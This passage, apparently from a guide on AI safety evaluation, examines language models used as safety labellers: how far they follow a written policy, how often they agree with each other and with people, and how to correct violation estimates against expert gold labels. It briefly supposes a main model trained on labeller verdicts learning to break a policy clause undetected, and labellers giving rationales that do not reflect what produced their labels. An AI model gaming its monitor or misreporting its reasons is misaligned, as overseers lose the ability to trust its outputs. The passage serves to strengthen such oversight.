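A model could label most items correctly without using the policy, because its training already gave it a standard of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. When they removed the policy from the instructions, average accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points.

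The researchers then changed the policy. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral mentions of a sensitive subject as unsafe. For a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the models changed only about 5% on average.

Most models labelled every item correctly when the only banned subject was ball sports, so they could evidently follow an unfamiliar rule. They also changed more than twice as many labels when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" but kept the same definitions. The word "unsafe" seems to make them fall back on the standard they learned in training. A developer could therefore use neutral labels, though Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable models may also be more vulnerable to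 false information.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether models' labels change when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. The models labelled records of agents' actions, and three people confirmed that each rewording was equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's labels and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, after subtracting the rate at which labels changed under identical instructions. Both models date from late 2025.

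Rewording caused no more label changes in GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, than repetition did. But the model gave conflicting labels in 6.3% of pairs of identical runs, so the problem is probably random inconsistency rather than sensitivity to wording. Weng and colleagues rate it "fragile", partly because many of its changes occurred on clear cases.

Intentional changes had a much larger effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the five models changed between 32% and 71% of their labels, almost always from unsafe to safe. This seems to conflict with the findings of Alloula and colleagues, but they reversed the rules for entire subjects, while Weng and colleagues relaxed the whole policy and deliberately included many borderline items. Models may be better at moving a threshold than at treating a normally forbidden subject as safe.

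Version 2 of L1 does neither, since it tells the labeller to disregard one kind of claim. Before relying on the model, the developer should have it label the same responses under both versions. The labels should change for responses like R3 and stay the same for R2.

### Agreement between models

Oesterling and colleagues had five models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, then used those labels to test their Annotator Policy Models. The five labelers were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models, released between mid-2024 and spring 2025. Every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items, even when both models came from the same developer. BeaverTails came without detailed guidelines, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

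A written policy and newer models don't guarantee better agreement. In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of models agreed on between 63% and 88% of items. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports a much worse result for three open models, the oldest from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B) and the newest from 2026 (Qwen3.5-27B). They were unanimous on about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, less than the 25% expected from three raters choosing at random between two labels.

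That result is weak evidence about good safety labellers, because the tests also covered general knowledge and the smallest model had only 4 billion parameters. But the study used the majority vote of these three models for its main results. With two possible labels, three models always produce a majority, even if their labels are close to random.

### Agreement with people

BabelSafe, by Zhao and colleagues, labels items by a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which date from mid-2025 to early 2026. To check the labels, the researchers then had ten people label each item in a sample, which contained 20 items of each of four kinds in each of the 13 language settings.

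Agreement was 81.6% overall, but it ranged from 88.1% for the simplest queries to 72.6% for responses, which the researchers had written to be close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Taking a majority vote among the ten people raised agreement on responses to 82.7%. For the remaining responses, about one in six, most people disagreed with the models or the vote was tied. The people were online workers, not policy experts, so they may have been wrong about some of these. An expert should still examine these responses before anyone treats the models' labels as gold labels.

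Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can label prompts well but responses poorly. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 94% of the simplest unsafe queries but only 44% of the unsafe responses, even though it had the relevant rule each time. A developer using L1 needs to test a labeller on responses, because the clause covers responses.

Other studies suggest that models can match people fairly well. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025, with three people on 80 examples. When scoring the severity of reasoning that models had written before answering, a model and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people. With only 80 examples, this difference of about four points could easily be due to chance.

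A model can also agree with people better than they agree with each other just by giving the most typical answer. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared models with 112 people who had rated the DICES chatbot conversations, measuring how closely their labels followed the share of people who considered a conversation unsafe. GPT-4, released in 2023, did better than about 81% of the raters. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was close to the median.

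GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of these the user had asked for advice, such as medical or legal advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found models unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. An overall agreement figure would not show this difference, so a developer should measure agreement on each clause of the policy separately.

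Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict whether white raters or another group (Black, Asian or Latinx raters) had found a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions did not correlate significantly with the real differences. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it had no examples of the groups' ratings. In the PLURIHARMS study, though, even GPT-5 relied on people's earlier ratings to improve its predictions, so it couldn't replace a survey of their views.

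### Stated reasons and shared mistakes

A model's reasoning is useful for checking its label, but it may not show what produced the label. Oesterling and colleagues raise this doubt about both models and people. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

Models can easily write a reason to fit a label. To train their own guard model, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules, a text and its label, and told it to treat the label as correct and explain it, so GPT-5 had to defend the label even if it was wrong. A guard trained on such explanations may learn to write convincing justifications that have no influence on its labels.

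As with a person's rationale, a better test is to change the fact the model cites. If the developer deletes the bypass paragraph from R3 and the label is still "unsafe", something else was affecting the judgement. The test is easier to run on a model than on a person, because the developer can start a fresh session each time and test hundreds of items in an afternoon.

Agreement between related models can also be misleading. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with three versions of the instructions to classify about 2.5 million responses. The average kappa between versions was 0.747, but the paper notes that this measures consistency, not agreement with people. If the model misapplies the word "entitled" under one version, it will probably do so under all three.

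Models from different developers are more independent, but they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. Weng and colleagues found little overlap between the items on which different models changed their labels after a rewording. A vote among different models should therefore remove many errors of that kind, but not a mistake they all share. If five models treat anyone with a flatmate as entitled to enter, they will all label R3 safe, and a filter that keeps only items with strong agreement will keep the mistake.

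### Checking a labeller against gold labels

To find shared mistakes, the developer needs experts to label a sample without seeing the model's answers. The developer should keep this sample separate from any examples used to improve the model's instructions. It can then calculate the model's sensitivity (the share of unsafe items caught) and specificity (the share of safe items passed), as it would for a human annotator.

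Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95, and 2% of 10,000 responses are unsafe:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The labeller flags 6.7% of responses, over three times the true rate of violations, and only 27% of the flagged responses are unsafe. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

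flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which 180 of the 670 flagged responses are unsafe, so someone still has to read all 670.

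The estimated violation rate also depends heavily on specificity when violations are rare. If the true rate is 2% and specificity is 0.94, the model will flag about 7.7% of responses, and a developer who still assumes a specificity of 0.95 will estimate a true rate of 3.2%. Measuring a specificity of about 0.95 to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 safe gold items, and measuring a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within five points takes about 140 unsafe ones. At a true rate of 2%, the experts would have to label around 7,000 random responses to find that many unsafe ones. Adding suspicious responses reduces the labelling needed but may overstate the labeller's sensitivity.

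The formula also works only while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the developer uses the labeller's verdicts to train the main model, which learns to break L1 in ways the labeller doesn't recognise. If sensitivity falls to 0.45, the flagged rate drops to 5.8%, and the formula with the old figures gives a true rate of about 0.9%. The developer would conclude that violations had halved when they hadn't changed. The developer therefore needs new gold labels after a significant change to the policy, the labeller or the main model.

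### What to leave to people

The practical case for model labellers is strong because they save so much human time. The Llama-3.1-8B study collected three labels for each of its roughly 2.5 million responses. At 30 seconds per label, one person would need about 61,000 hours to do this, or about 30 years of full-time work. The study flagged only 5,502 responses for a human audit.

Using models also means that fewer people have to read violent or abusive text, but those who still do may see more of it. In the worked example, 2% of ordinary responses are unsafe, compared with 27% of flagged ones, so someone who reviews only flagged responses will see unsafe ones over 13 times as often. A developer should use some of the money it saves to limit reviewers' hours and pay for support.

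The main drawback is the loss of an independent check. Related models may write the responses, label them for training and label the test results, so a mistake they share could pass through every stage. Developers already rely on models for testing. OpenAI, for example, used model graders to measure how safely gpt-oss-safeguard behaves as a chatbot. Model graders can cover far more responses than people could read, but developers should regularly compare their labels with ones that people have given independently.

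For L1, a model could label every response while people decided what counts as a correct label. A model can suggest wording, but the developer is responsible for value choices, such as whether to believe an unverified claim, and should leave them to people. People should also produce the gold labels and adjudicate cases like the original R3, where the policy allows two readings. Checking where models disagree takes little effort and can find some of these cases.

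People should also audit a random sample of responses that the labeller didn't flag, because reviewing only flagged responses would never reveal what the labeller misses. The work is slow: in the worked example, an audit of 1,000 unflagged responses would find only about two violations. Ten such audits would find about 20, enough for a reviewer to start looking for a pattern.
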